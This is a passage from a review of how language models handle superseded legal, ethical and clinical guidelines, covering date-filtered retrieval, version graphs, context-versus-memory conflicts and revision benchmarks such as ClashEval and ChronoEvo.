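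The size of an edit was a poor guide to its effect. One amendment to the bankruptcy act replaced "the two preceding sections" with a reference to a single section. This removed a protection for buyers that the outcome of a 1996 case depended on. Measures that check only citations barely detect when a model uses the wrong version, because it cites the correct section number either way.

A loss of 0.45 out of 10 is modest, and using the current text usually did not reverse the verdict. For amended law, the models agreed with the court in 59.2% of answers when given the right version and 57.6% when given the current one. Most of the loss was in the reasoning. But these were fairly weak models. The better ones tended to lose more when given the wrong version, probably because they made more use of the text. Akarajaradwong and colleagues didn't run the comparison on the strongest proprietary models.

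Those models were also tested with a search tool that returned only the law in force on the decision date. The five best scored within 0.4 points of what they scored when given the provisions the court used. So for the best current models, finding the right provision is a small problem once software has filtered the law by date.

### Dates, links and filters

The repairs all rest on information that similarity scores leave out. A system for professional standards could apply them in this order:

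1. **Record when each provision applies.** Next to each passage, the system stores the issuer, the jurisdiction, the day the text took effect and the day it ceased to apply. The 2002 wording of Standard 1.02 runs from June 2003 to the end of May 2010. The amended wording runs from 1 June 2010 and has no end date yet.
2. **Link each version to its successor.** A code can't contain its own end date, because nobody knows it at the time of printing. When a new version arrives, a supersession link from the old one supplies that date. The old text stays in the collection for past cases.
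3. **Work out which date matters.** For a complaint to the APA this is the date of the conduct. Prior and colleagues took the date from the question with a simple pattern matcher, which could go wrong on a complaint from 2012 about an order from 2009.
4. **Filter first, then rank.** A version qualifies for date *t* only if start ≤ *t* < end. For the 2009 order, only the 2002 wording remains, however closely the other one resembles the question.

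The dates have to be those of the provision, not of the document it appears in. For example, the date in the page footer of the APA's 2017 pamphlet is more than six years too late for Standard 1.02. If a system held only the 2002 and 2017 printings, took its dates from the footers, and was asked about an order from 2012, its date filter would exclude the pamphlet and the system would incorrectly return the 2002 wording.

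Some systems use dates as one of several factors in ranking passages. In Xu's design, similarity makes up 35% of a passage's score and freshness 25%, while trust and links to other passages make up the rest. On a small artificial test, this raised the share of questions for which the right passage ranked first from 31% to 62% and cut stale answers from 35% to 13%.

A weighted score can still let an expired text through, and freshness is a poor measure of validity. By default, Xu's freshness value halves every 30 days, while a text outside its period of validity gets a fixed 0.05. A rule still in force falls below 0.05 after about 130 days, so the formula, taken literally, would then rate it as less fresh than an expired rule. The World Medical Association, for example, kept one version of the Declaration of Helsinki in force for eleven years. An operator can change these settings, but filtering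 by validity avoids the problem.

### What a version graph adds

Filters can't answer every question about versions. For example, someone may want to know when the APA removed the permission to follow the law. The old wording of Standard 1.02 includes the permission and the new wording omits it, but neither gives the date of the change. The current code records the 2010 change in a note on its history. When a document has no such note, the answer can be found only by comparing two versions.

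VersionRAG, a system that Stuhlmann and colleagues built, answers questions about documents with several versions by using a version graph, which links each document to its versions in order and each version to its passages. When the system indexes a collection, it also compares neighboring versions and stores a description of every change. A language model then classifies each question. If the question is about the content of one version, the system searches only that version, and if it is about a change, the system looks up the stored descriptions.

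In the first published results, VersionRAG was 90% accurate, compared with 58% for ordinary retrieval. Stuhlmann and colleagues have since tested it on larger sets of questions. On 869 questions about software documentation, it reached 84% to 94% depending on the language model, while ordinary retrieval reached 34% to 58%. On 547 questions about five amended UK Acts, VersionRAG reached 68% to 75% and ordinary retrieval 21% to 26%.

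A plain filter on document and version labels achieves most of the gain without a graph. With one of the models, the filter scored 85.5% on the software questions, compared with 86.1% for the graph without its stored changes and 94.4% for the complete system. A hospital that only wants answers from the guideline in force could therefore manage with well-kept labels. Storing changes is worth the effort when people ask what is new.

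The legal questions are harder partly because amendments can be tiny. For example, two versions of a schedule to the Localism Act 2011, each about 105 kilobytes, differ in a single subparagraph. No legal practitioner reviewed the questions. Stuhlmann and colleagues leave a fuller treatment of in-force dates to later work.

Real archives also have gaps. When the researchers removed about three quarters of the software versions, the share of cases in which the system named the exact version that introduced a feature fell from 82% to 20%. But in 85% of cases, it still correctly placed the change between two of the remaining versions.

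### Can a model tell that a document is out of date?

A model might notice that a guideline is superseded even if nobody has recorded it. Ouyang and colleagues gave models both versions of a fact and tested whether they recognized the outdated one. Llama 3.1 8B recognized it 59% of the time and Qwen 2.5 7B 41%.

Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested newer models as checkers that review an answer before it reaches the user. They used 48 cases in which one internet technical standard had replaced another. Each answer cited the old standard for a date after it had been replaced. The checker received the titles, dates and abstracts of both standards, without any sentence that mentioned the replacement. In some conditions it also received a line from a record of replacements.

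With a correct record, all four models caught nearly every outdated citation. Shah and colleagues then deleted half the replacements from the record, so it wrongly listed 24 old standards as in force. The table below shows how many of those 24 each model caught.

| Model | Texts only | Texts and faulty record | Texts and faulty record, with a warning that it is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
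| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

The models could often identify the replacement from the texts, but they mostly stopped flagging the old standard once an official-looking record listed it as in force. Changing that line to "no replacement recorded", which was true, led them to flag it again in few of those cases. A database that marks every guideline as current until someone enters a replacement could therefore be worse than no database for finding the guideline that applies. A warning that the record may be incomplete is easy to add and helped three of the four models.

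The warning also brought back false alarms. As a control, the researchers used 48 standards that a later document had updated but not replaced. From the texts alone, the models wrongly judged that 6 to 9 of them had been replaced, and in each of these errors the two titles were nearly identical. The models seem to treat close resemblance as a sign of replacement. That often works for technical standards, but it could mislead a model about an ethics code that its issuer has amended in only a few places. The study also gave the checker both documents, but if a search returns only the old guideline, the checker has no successor to compare it with.

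Developers also cannot assume that a model will correctly identify which documents replace which from the documents themselves. In *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025) gave five models the full text of US Supreme Court decisions that explicitly overruled earlier ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro named every overruled case correctly for 73% of the 236 decisions, and GPT-5 for 71%. For decisions before 1882, GPT-5's rate was only 35%. The opinions are long, with a median of more than 17,000 words, and models have improved since 2025, but a publisher's own list of replacements is still a safer source where one exists.

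### Agents that search for themselves

Many current systems let the model run its own searches, so in principle it could look for a guideline's effective date as a human researcher would. Guan and colleagues tried this on their clinical guideline questions with two sets of search tools, ToolUniverse and Biomni. As the previous section described, GPT-5 did better on current recommendations with one set and worse with the other. Neither set changed GPT-4.1's result by more than about one point.

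Searching helped more with older guidelines, which the models recalled poorly. On questions that named a past edition, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 38% to 52% with ToolUniverse and to 44% with Biomni, but about half of the answers were still wrong. In one failure that Guan and colleagues examined, the agent found the correct guideline in a medical archive, then ran a general web search that added other documents, and answered incorrectly. They attribute the error to the conflict between the sources, though one case isn't enough to tell how common this is.

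An agent must also decide to search. A model that has learned the old rule well may not look anything up, and its confidence is a poor signal of whether it needs to. In the audit of Indian contract law, Meta AI gave many wrong verdicts with near-total confidence.

The Thai benchmark provides the nearest evidence. On its 500-case leaderboard, four of the 33 models never used the search tool, and a fifth used it on about one case in three. All five scored slightly lower with the tool available than without it. They also recalled very little Thai law from memory, so knowledge of the law doesn't explain why they searched so little. Every proprietary model averaged at least five searches per case, including Claude Fable 5.1, which scored 7.4 from memory alone. Good recall of the law evidently doesn't stop a strong model from searching when it is given a formal legal case, but a casual question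 from a busy doctor might be different.

The German study is harder to interpret. With web search available, GPT-5.1 got full marks for applying the right version on only 17% of the recent amendments, compared with 14% from memory. It may have rarely searched, or it may have found the old text when it did. Prior and colleagues didn't report how often it searched. DeepSeek received web results whether or not it requested them and also gained little, so poor search results alone could explain GPT-5.1's small gain.

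None of these studies measured a model's confidence in an outdated rule and then recorded whether it searched. A direct test would take questions that a model answers from memory with the old rule, sort them by the model's confidence, and compare how often it uses an optional search tool at each level. Until someone runs that test, developers can avoid the risk by making the software search for every question, as the date-filtered systems in the German study did.

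## When a model follows a retrieved text that contradicts its memory

Suppose the search has added the 2024 hepatitis B guideline to the prompt, with its treatment threshold of 2,000 IU/mL. Most of what the model learned from about this threshold gives 20,000. The third premise is that the model will answer 2,000.

Researchers have mainly tested these conflicts with simple facts, such as who directed a film or what a drug's maximum daily dose is. They usually put a false claim in the document to be sure that it contradicts what the model learned. What a guideline recommends is also a fact, so the results should apply to it fairly well. But judging a case by the new rule takes more than reporting it, and a model might report the rule without applying it.

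### Early experiments with opposite results

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) found in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* that models often kept the answer they had learned. The researchers took questions that a model answered correctly with a supporting passage, then replaced the answer in the passage with another name. In one altered passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917. The model still answered Germany when asked whom the United States fought in the First World War.

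They summarized such results with the memorization ratio:

M = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

Here *p_o* is the share of answers that repeat the original and *p_s* is the share that give the substitute. The ratio excludes answers that match neither.

A model trained on questions from Google searches gave the original answer up to 20% of the time, and a model trained on news questions up to 75%. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) reports an overall figure of about 47%. Larger models gave the original answer more often. On questions similar to those in training, the memorization ratio rose from under 15% to at least 50% as the models grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters.

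Much of this resistance came from how the researchers had trained the models. The ratio was 27% when the answer to a test question had also appeared as an answer in the training questions, and 1.5% when it hadn't. Adding altered passages to the training data reduced the 27% to 2%.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that the altered passages were unconvincing. A passage on the American capital still mentions the Washington Monument after "Washington D.C." is replaced with "London". So they had ChatGPT write new passages supporting the false answers. One described Néma, a town in Mauritania, as the capital of the Kingdom of France and the site of the royal palace.

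Given two such passages, ChatGPT kept its memorized answer 3.7% of the time and GPT-4 did so 8.9% of the time. ChatGPT therefore followed the passages about 96% of the time, which matches the figure Jeripity Venkata contrasts with the 47%.

The number of passages also matters. Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, tested a system that reads many retrieved passages together. On the Google questions, its memorization ratio was below 3.6%.

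A clinical guideline is coherent and gives reasons, so it is more like the passages in the later experiments than like a sentence with one name swapped. But those passages were false, and a model that accepts any fluent text will follow a superseded guideline as readily as a current one.

### How far a document should move an answer

Probability theory provides a standard for comparison. Suppose a model gives the old norm a probability of 90% and the new one 10%, and then receives a document that states the new norm. Such a document would turn up 95 times in 100 if the new norm were in force. It would turn up 5 times in 100 if it weren't, perhaps because someone had uploaded a draft. The document is therefore 19 times likelier if the new norm is in force, and Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by that number:

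odds after reading = odds before reading × 19

The odds on the new norm rise from 1:9 to 19:9, a probability of 19/28, or about 68%. If the model had started at 99% for the old norm, the odds would rise from 1:99 to 19:99, a probability of only about 16%, so a rational reader would still answer with the old norm.

A second document of the same quality would raise the probability of the new norm to about 78%, but only if it were independent of the first, which another copy of the same guideline would not be.

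The model's initial confidence in its remembered answer may be too high. A probability of 99% is reasonable for the capital of France, but it should be lower for a treatment threshold that a panel reviews every few years, because the panel may have revised it after the model's training data ended. Frequent repetition of the old threshold in that data is good evidence of what the rule was, but weak evidence that it still applies.

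Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, defined two scores for how far a model actually moves. The persuasion score measures how much a text *c* changes the model's answers to a question *q*:

ψ(c, q) = Σ p(a | c, q) · log [ p(a | c, q) / p(a | q) ]

The sum runs over all possible answers *a*. Each term compares the probability of *a* when the text is in the prompt to its probability without the text. A score of 0 means the text did not change these probabilities. With natural logarithms, the score is in nats.

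The susceptibility score measures how easily text in general changes the answers to a question. It is the average persuasion score over the texts that might come before the question, weighted by how likely each text is:

χ(q) = Σ p(c) · ψ(c, q)

The table below applies the persuasion score to the example. In every row, the reader follows Bayes' rule, and the document is 19 times as likely if the new norm is in force as if it is not.

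| Old norm before reading | New norm after reading | Persuasion score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 0.49 nats |
| 90% | 68% | 0.97 nats |
| 95% | 50% | 0.83 nats |
| 99% | 16% | 0.31 nats |

A higher final probability of the new norm doesn't always mean a higher score. The reader who started undecided ends up the most convinced, but scores fairly low because there was less to change.

The score also does not measure direction, so a text that pushed a model toward a third, wrong threshold could score highly. *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes a score for how far a text shifts the answers toward a chosen target, which for a guideline would be the current recommendation.

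Du and colleagues applied their scores to six Pythia models, using 122 kinds of facts about real and invented people, places and things. They expected text to have less effect on answers about the real ones, which appeared in the models' training data. With open questions, the effect was clearly smaller for 73 of the 122 kinds of facts. In one model they examined closely, susceptibility also fell somewhat as the name and the answer appeared together more often in the training data (a correlation of −0.23).

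Confident wording, such as "Definitely, the capital is ...", made texts more persuasive for yes-or-no questions but generally not for open ones. Pythia models are small and old by current standards, and they were not trained to follow instructions. The researchers also looked only at the first fragment of each answer.

### Confidence and distance

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested six stronger models on 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places. Each question came with a document containing the answer. They then changed the answer in the document by varying amounts, multiplying most numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10.

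One question was about the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation in adults. The reference answer was 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory. The table shows its answer with each version of the document.

| Dose in the document | GPT-4o's answer |
|---|---|
| 3 mg | 20 mg |
| 12 mg | 20 mg |
| 30 mg (correct) | 30 mg |
| 45 mg | 45 mg |
| 300 mg | 20 mg |

GPT-4o accepted the correct dose and a moderately wrong one, but rejected the more extreme values. Across the benchmark, the further the document's answer was from the model's own, the less often the model adopted it.

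Wu and colleagues also found that a model followed the document less often when it was more confident in the answer it gave without one. They estimated confidence from the probabilities the model assigned to the words of that answer. The slope of this relationship ranged from −0.1 to −0.45, depending on the subject and the model. At −0.45, a 10-percentage-point increase in confidence corresponds to a 4.5-point drop in how often the model follows the document.

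This effect is much weaker than in the Bayesian example, where raising the starting confidence from 90% to 99% lowers the probability of the new norm by 52 points. A slope of −0.45 implies a drop of about 4 points. The comparison is inexact because the probability of a string of words is only a rough measure of confidence.

Overall, GPT-4o followed a wrong document over a correct memory 61% of the time, and Claude Opus did so 31% of the time. The reverse case, where the document is right and the memory is wrong, matters more for retrieving current guidelines. In that case, both models followed the document about 90% of the time and kept their own answer about 4% of the time. Most of the remaining answers matched neither.

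The effect of distance could still lead a model to reject a large revision. The hepatitis B threshold fell to a tenth of its former value, as large a reduction as any in ClashEval. A model can't tell from the size of a change whether a panel revised the threshold or someone mistyped it. But when Siepmann and colleagues attached the complete WHO guideline, GPT-4 applied the new threshold correctly. This is only one case, but a full guideline gives a model more reason to accept a surprising number than a page where only the number was changed.

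Distance is harder to define for an ethics code. The two versions of Standard 1.02 share most of their words but can lead to opposite verdicts on the same order. ClashEval doesn't include rules like these.

The wording of the prompt changed the results too. Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4 a strict instruction to rely only on the document and a loose one to use "reasonable judgment". With the loose instruction, it followed the document less often, and its confidence had more effect on whether it did.

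The researchers also tried to help models reject wrong documents. They had the model answer with and without the document, then kept the answer whose probability ranked higher among answers produced the same way. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 62% to 75%, but it gave a wrong answer from memory despite a correct document about four times as often as before.

That trade-off was worthwhile in ClashEval because most of its documents were wrong. When a hospital has already removed superseded guidelines, nearly all its documents are correct, so the same adjustment could easily do more harm than good.

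### A new document that repeats the old answer

Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024), in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, ran a test closer to ordinary retrieval. They collected questions from six sets that a model had answered wrongly from memory, then gave the model a real passage with the right answer to each.

Models rarely kept their old answer. On average, Llama 2 7B did so in 1.6% of cases, Mixtral 8x7B in 2.2% and GPT-3.5 in 3.5%. They far more often misread the passage and gave a new wrong answer, as Llama 2 7B did in 21% of cases. It answered correctly in 77%.

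When a model did keep its old answer, that answer often appeared somewhere in the passage. One question asked for the main performer at a Super Bowl halftime show. The passage named Coldplay as the headliner and Beyoncé as a guest. The model had answered Beyoncé from memory, and it gave the same answer after reading the passage.

Llama 2 7B was 4 to 11 percentage points more likely to keep its old answer when that answer appeared in the retrieved passage, depending on the set of questions. Kortukov and colleagues call this parametric bias. To check that the old answer was causing the failures, they added it after the passage under the label "Unrelated text". On the Google questions, Llama 2 7B then kept its old answer in 12.5% of cases, up from 1.4%. The average increase over all six sets was 7.9 points, compared with 4.8 for the larger Llama 2 70B.

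Removing the old answer from passages that contained it made models keep that answer somewhat less often, but they didn't answer correctly more often. Instead, they mostly made a different mistake, which suggests that some of these passages were hard for them to read.

This matters for professional standards because documents about a revision often quote the old text, as the APA's notice of its 2010 amendments does. Many revised guidelines include a table that sets each old recommendation beside the new one. Ordinary web pages often contain outdated answers too. For questions whose answers change over time, Kortukov and colleagues found the model's memorized answer on 23% to 33% of the source pages, and roughly half of those answers were wrong.

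A clear label such as "previous recommendation" might help a model identify which rule is out of date, though the researchers didn't test that. But the models they tested didn't reliably ignore text labeled "Unrelated text". Newer models probably handle such labels better.

Models are more likely to keep a memorized answer when a passage supports it. Xie and colleagues gave models one passage supporting the memorized answer and one supporting a different answer. GPT-4 chose the memorized answer more than 60% of the time, and about 80% of the time for questions about the most popular subjects. Even when two passages supported the different answer and one supported the memorized answer, it chose the memorized answer half the time.

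The passages supporting the old answer included text written by the models themselves, which may have given that answer an advantage. Still, the result may help explain why a single outdated passage did so much damage in the Wikipedia tests by Ouyang and colleagues, because the passage may have agreed with the model's memory as well as contradicted the current text.

### The three-regimes study

Jeripity Venkata argues that the early experiments disagreed partly because they put models in different situations. He distinguishes three, which he calls regimes:

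1. **A document alone.** The model receives one text and a question. How convincing the text is should matter most.
2. **Open competition.** The model's earlier answer and a text that contradicts it are both in the prompt. How well the model learned the fact should matter most.
3. **An instruction about sources.** The task tells the model whether to use the text or its own knowledge, and this should outweigh everything else.

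He tested five models with 9,970 calls. The main experiment used 450 questions, mostly about creative works, split into three equal groups by how many people view the subject's Wikipedia page. Each document was a single false sentence that named, for example, the wrong director of a film.

The models answered first with no document and then in three further conditions. In the simplest, the false sentence came directly before the question. In another, the prompt also reminded the model of its earlier answer with the words "You said". In the last, the earlier answer appeared as the model's own turn in a conversation, and the user then wrote that a new source disagreed. These tests took 8,970 calls. The other 1,000 calls used 100 of the questions to compare an instruction to use only the document with an instruction to use the model's own knowledge because the document might contain errors.

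The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the false sentence.

| Model | Document alone | Reminded of its answer | After answering in the conversation | Told to use only the document | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 94.2 | 85.1 | 100 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 98.2 | 84.0 | 100 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 97.1 | 96.0 | 100 | 11.8 |
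| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 80.2 | 53.4 | 100 | 70.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 70.0 | 72.5 | 100 | 50.6 |

With the document alone, four of the five models followed it almost every time, even for the best-known subjects. Llama was the exception and followed it for 95% of the obscure subjects but only 72% of the well-known ones. The other four may be treating the question as a reading exercise, in which the right answer is whatever the document states. They don't seem to be weighing evidence by Bayes' rule, because then they would follow the document less often where they were more certain.

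Once a model had answered in the conversation, certainty mattered much more. Claude switched to the false answer for 95% of the obscure subjects and 72% of the well-known ones, and GPT-5.5 did so for 95% and 71%. Gemini barely changed. DeepSeek's overall figure is low partly because about a quarter of its replies were evasive and gave neither answer.

The instruction about sources had the largest effect. When told to rely on their own knowledge, Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini could ignore the false sentence almost completely, but DeepSeek still followed the false sentence in 71% of cases.

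The study has several weaknesses. The models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly to begin with, so on many questions there was little correct knowledge for the sentence to override. The phrase "New source disagrees" appeared only in the conversation condition, and it may have made the models less likely to accept the sentence. Jeripity Venkata didn't compare convincing with unconvincing documents, so his explanation of the difference between Longpre's results and Xie's relies on their experiments.

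In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) compared the effect of a single false sentence with that of a coherent passage elaborating on it, using 31 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. The passage made the false answer more probable in every model, typically by 0.19. Coherence may not be the only reason, because adding a paragraph about plant cells between the false sentence and the question had a similar effect in some Pythia models, although it had the opposite effect in several other models.

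They also found that small changes to a question's wording can greatly affect how often a model answers from memory. In Qwen3-14B, the share of memorized answers differed by as much as 95 percentage points between a plain question about a country's capital and a sentence to complete that began "Of course, the capital of". Larger models relied more on memory on average, but the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant had no consistent effect. It made Qwen3 models rely on memory less and the standard Ministral assistants rely on it more.

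For professional standards, a user's phrasing may therefore determine which version of a rule the model uses. "What does the 2024 guideline recommend for this patient?" is close to an instruction to use the document, while "Should I treat this patient?" doesn't mention a source, so the model may be more likely to use the old threshold. Jeripity Venkata suggests telling models to check unverified sources against their own knowledge, as partial protection against planted falsehoods. If the source is a genuine guideline from after the model's cutoff, the same instruction could make the model return to the rule that the guideline replaced.

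It also matters whether the model answers before it sees the guideline. A doctor might ask a chatbot for the treatment threshold, get the old one, and then paste in the new guideline. When tested in this situation, Claude and GPT-5.5 followed the document about 85% of the time. GPT-4 also answered first in the hepatitis B study, but it still did well once it had the guideline. A system can avoid the problem by retrieving the guideline before the model's first answer.

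### Facts that change and facts that people repeat

Du and colleagues found that a document is less likely to change a model's answer when the subject is familiar to the model. Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *DYNAMICQA*, proposed that whether a fact changes over time matters more. They expected facts that have changed to be harder to update with a document, because the model has learned several versions of them (an intra-memory conflict).

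They measured how changeable a fact is by its edit history in Wikidata, a public database of facts. Their dataset has 2,495 questions about facts that editors had changed more than once and a similar number about facts with no recorded edits. It also has 694 questions about disputed facts, taken from Wikipedia articles on controversial subjects. For the changing and unchanging facts, they took a real Wikipedia passage and made a second version with a different but similar answer.

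They tested three models with about 7 billion parameters. To measure a passage's effect, they adapted the persuasion score of Du and colleagues. Their version samples several complete answers and groups them by meaning, so that two phrasings of the same answer don't count as a change.

Passages influenced the models most on facts that never or rarely change. Augenstein, a coauthor, calls this counterintuitive because a document is least likely to contain a real update to such facts. She reports that a fact's changeability was the most consistent predictor that a passage would have little effect, ahead of its popularity. According to Jeripity Venkata's summary of the results, persuasion correlated at −0.27 with changeability and −0.10 with popularity.

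The score itself may explain part of this. In the Bayesian table, the undecided reader had a persuasion score of only 0.49 but ended up 95% sure of the new norm. A model that has learned several versions of a fact may also start out undecided, so a low score wouldn't necessarily mean that it kept the old answer. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because when Marjanović and colleagues measured the models' uncertainty directly, it didn't predict how much a passage would persuade them.

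Jeripity Venkata tested the two ideas against each other using his 450 questions. He counted the edits to each subject's Wikidata entry and compared them with its Wikipedia page views. The two measures were uncorrelated (−0.002). After a model had committed to an answer, more page views predicted more resistance to the document, but the number of edits did not predict resistance.

The results conflict less than they seem to. Most of Jeripity Venkata's questions had fixed answers, such as the director of an old film. He also counted edits to the whole entry, whereas Marjanović and colleagues counted edits to the particular fact. A popular actor's entry might have hundreds of edits even though the relevant fact never changed. Jeripity Venkata suggests that popularity may matter more for stable facts, and how often a fact changes may matter more for facts that do change.

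The effect of popularity varies between models. Fouilhé and colleagues found a clear effect of how common a country's name is in 17 of their 31 models, but none in Qwen3-32B, the largest. One possible reason is that models trained on enough text learn even rare facts firmly.

Professional guidelines are both revised and widely repeated, so both theories predict that models will show some resistance to retrieved updates. If repetition matters most, models should most resist changes to a famous rule that stood for years, such as the old hepatitis B threshold, whereas if changeability matters most, they should most resist changes to a rule with many past versions, such as advice on treating COVID-19. An obscure hospital protocol that changes every year would distinguish the two theories, because only the second predicts that a model will have difficulty following the new version.

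The guideline changes that Guan and colleagues collected could help settle this. Researchers could group them by the number of earlier versions and by how often the old rule appears in public training data, then give models the current text and count how often the models still follow the old rule in each group.

The answer matters most when the prompt also contains the old rule or the model has already stated it. With one current document and a neutral question, the strongest models in the three-regimes study followed the text at least 97% of the time, even for well-known subjects, so there was little resistance of either kind to observe. But the models only had to replace one name with another, while a revised guideline can make several changes in the same paragraph.

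## Noticing a revision and applying all of it

The fourth premise is that a model applies all of the retrieved text. When a revision makes several changes, a model can apply one correctly and miss the others.

### Four measures of one answer

Zeng and colleagues built a benchmark called ChronoEvo to measure this. They scored each answer on several yes-or-no questions, including these four:

- Recognition: does the answer reflect the direction or meaning of the revision?
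- Clinical correctness: does it agree with the current recommendation?
- Full incorporation: does it include every clinically important part of the revision?
- Outdated-content retention: does it wrongly keep guidance that the revision replaced?

The hepatitis B criterion shows how a model can notice a revision without applying all of it. The criterion now requires a viral load above 2,000 IU/mL, down from 20,000, and an above-normal level of the liver enzyme ALT. The answers and scores below are invented.

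| Answer | Recognition | Correctness | Full incorporation | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat above 2,000 IU/mL if ALT is above normal | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Patients with raised ALT now qualify at a much lower viral load | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Treat above 2,000 IU/mL, whatever the ALT | Yes | No | No | No |
| Treat above 2,000 IU/mL if ALT is above normal, but only monitor patients below 20,000 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
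| Treat above 20,000 IU/mL if ALT is above normal | No | No | No | Yes |

The answer about a "much lower viral load" is true, but without the new figure it doesn't help with a patient whose load is 3,000. Following the answer that omits ALT would put some patients on treatment that this criterion doesn't support.

### The ChronoEvo results

Zeng and colleagues used GPT-5 to search the guideline histories in TempoMed, a dataset by Guan and colleagues, for pairs in which one guideline directly revised another. They had the full text of both versions for 379 pairs. GPT-5 extracted 1,849 changed recommendations from these pairs and then checked each against both documents, which left 1,709. About a third are additions, and the rest fall into 11 other types, such as removals, replacements and dose changes.

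The researchers wrote prompts for three conditions. In the full-evidence condition, the model received the earlier recommendation and a passage from the updated guideline, each with its year, and was told to update the recommendation. In the prior-only condition, it received only the earlier recommendation, and in the closed-book condition, it received neither text. The recognition and incorporation scores come from the full-evidence condition, so the models had the new text and instructions to apply it.

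The table shows the percentage of revisions that passed each measure, for ten of the 14 models.

| Model | Recognition | Clinical correctness | Full incorporation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.4 | 74.0 | 50.7 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 92.5 | 86.0 | 55.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8 | 80.2 | 58.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94.1 | 84.1 | 59.6 |
| MedGemma-27B | 94.1 | 82.6 | 60.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.0 | 83.0 | 63.2 |
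| Phi-4 | 93.9 | 84.6 | 67.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 97.2 | 89.2 | 75.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 97.1 | 91.0 | 76.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0 | 91.6 | 77.9 |

All 14 models recognized many more revisions than they fully incorporated. Larger models usually did better at both, but within a model family, size did not significantly narrow the gap between recognizing revisions and incorporating them. Medical training did not solve the problem either, since MedGemma-27B incorporated fewer revisions than Phi-4, a general model.

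The danger is smaller than the gap suggests, though. GPT-5.6 Sol left 22% of revisions incomplete, but only about 8% of its answers were clinically wrong. Most of its incomplete answers agreed with the current guideline but left something out.

The design may also have made the models look less thorough than they are. The prompt asked for a direct and concise recommendation, which could have encouraged them to drop qualifiers. The models were given a supporting passage rather than the whole guideline, so any detail in the reference answer that the passage lacked could only have come from memory.

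GPT-5 extracted the revisions, verified them and graded the answers, so its mistakes could affect every stage. When GPT-5.6 Sol regraded all of Qwen3-4B's answers, the gap was almost the same (31.4 points instead of 32.3). Two surgeons graded 300 answers without seeing GPT-5's grades. They judged that 92% of the answers recognized the revision, 79% were clinically correct and 52% fully incorporated the revision. GPT-5's figure for full incorporation was slightly higher, at 57%.

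The surgeons graded 61 of the 144 incomplete answers as clinically wrong, compared with only one of the 156 complete answers. The sample overrepresented some revision types, so these proportions may not hold for the whole benchmark.

### What the incomplete answers got wrong

Zeng and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B failed to fully incorporate 41.5% of revisions, but only 5.9% of its answers retained outdated guidance. Retention could therefore account for at most about one in seven incomplete answers. Other common errors were leaving out a condition, misstating the strength of a recommendation, and applying a recommendation to the wrong group of patients.

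The odds that a model fully incorporated an updated recommendation fell by about half when the recommendation was one standard deviation longer. They rose when the old and new recommendations shared more wording. Much of the problem therefore looks like ordinary incompleteness, which would probably also occur with a guideline that had never changed.

Results also varied by type of revision. When the new guideline replaced one recommendation with another, Qwen3-4B recognized 94.5% of the changes but fully incorporated only 41.1%. For removals, it fully incorporated 72.0%. That difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. However, the benchmark has only about 75 revisions of each of these two types, and the variation across all 12 types could be due to chance.

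Retention was most common when a revision adjusted a recommendation but otherwise left it in place. It reached 10.7% for changes in strength or certainty and 10.6% for revisions that extended a recommendation to more patients, compared with 3.0% for additions. A lower rate is expected for additions because the earlier guideline had no such recommendation to retain.

The 2010 amendment to Standard 1.02 is most like a replacement, because it removed a permission and added a limit in the same provision. If the medical results carry over, a small model given both versions would usually notice that the rule had become stricter but would often miss part of the change.

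Zeng and colleagues also tried prompting Qwen3-4B to prioritize the updated evidence over conflicting earlier guidance. Retention fell from 5.9% to 4.3%, and clinical correctness rose from 80.2% to 82.6%. Full incorporation barely changed, from 58.5% to 59.3%, a difference that could easily be chance. This makes sense if most failures are omissions, because a model can follow an instruction about conflicts and still omit the ALT condition.

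### Old guidance from the prompt or from memory

In ChronoEvo, the prompt included the earlier recommendation, so a model that retained it could have copied it from the prompt rather than fallen back on its memory.

Models make this mistake with material they can't have learned. In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) gave 39 models lists that repeatedly assigned new values to the same categories, such as "impressionism" and later "baroque" for visual art, and asked for the latest value. The order was random, so training could not have taught the models which value was current. Average accuracy was 94% with three values per category and 3% with 300. More than half of the wrong answers were earlier values for the same category, and almost none were values that weren't in the list.

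*Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) had already reported a similar decline, and telling models to ignore the earlier input helped only a little. ChronoEvo is at the easy end of this scale because each prompt contains one old recommendation and one new passage.

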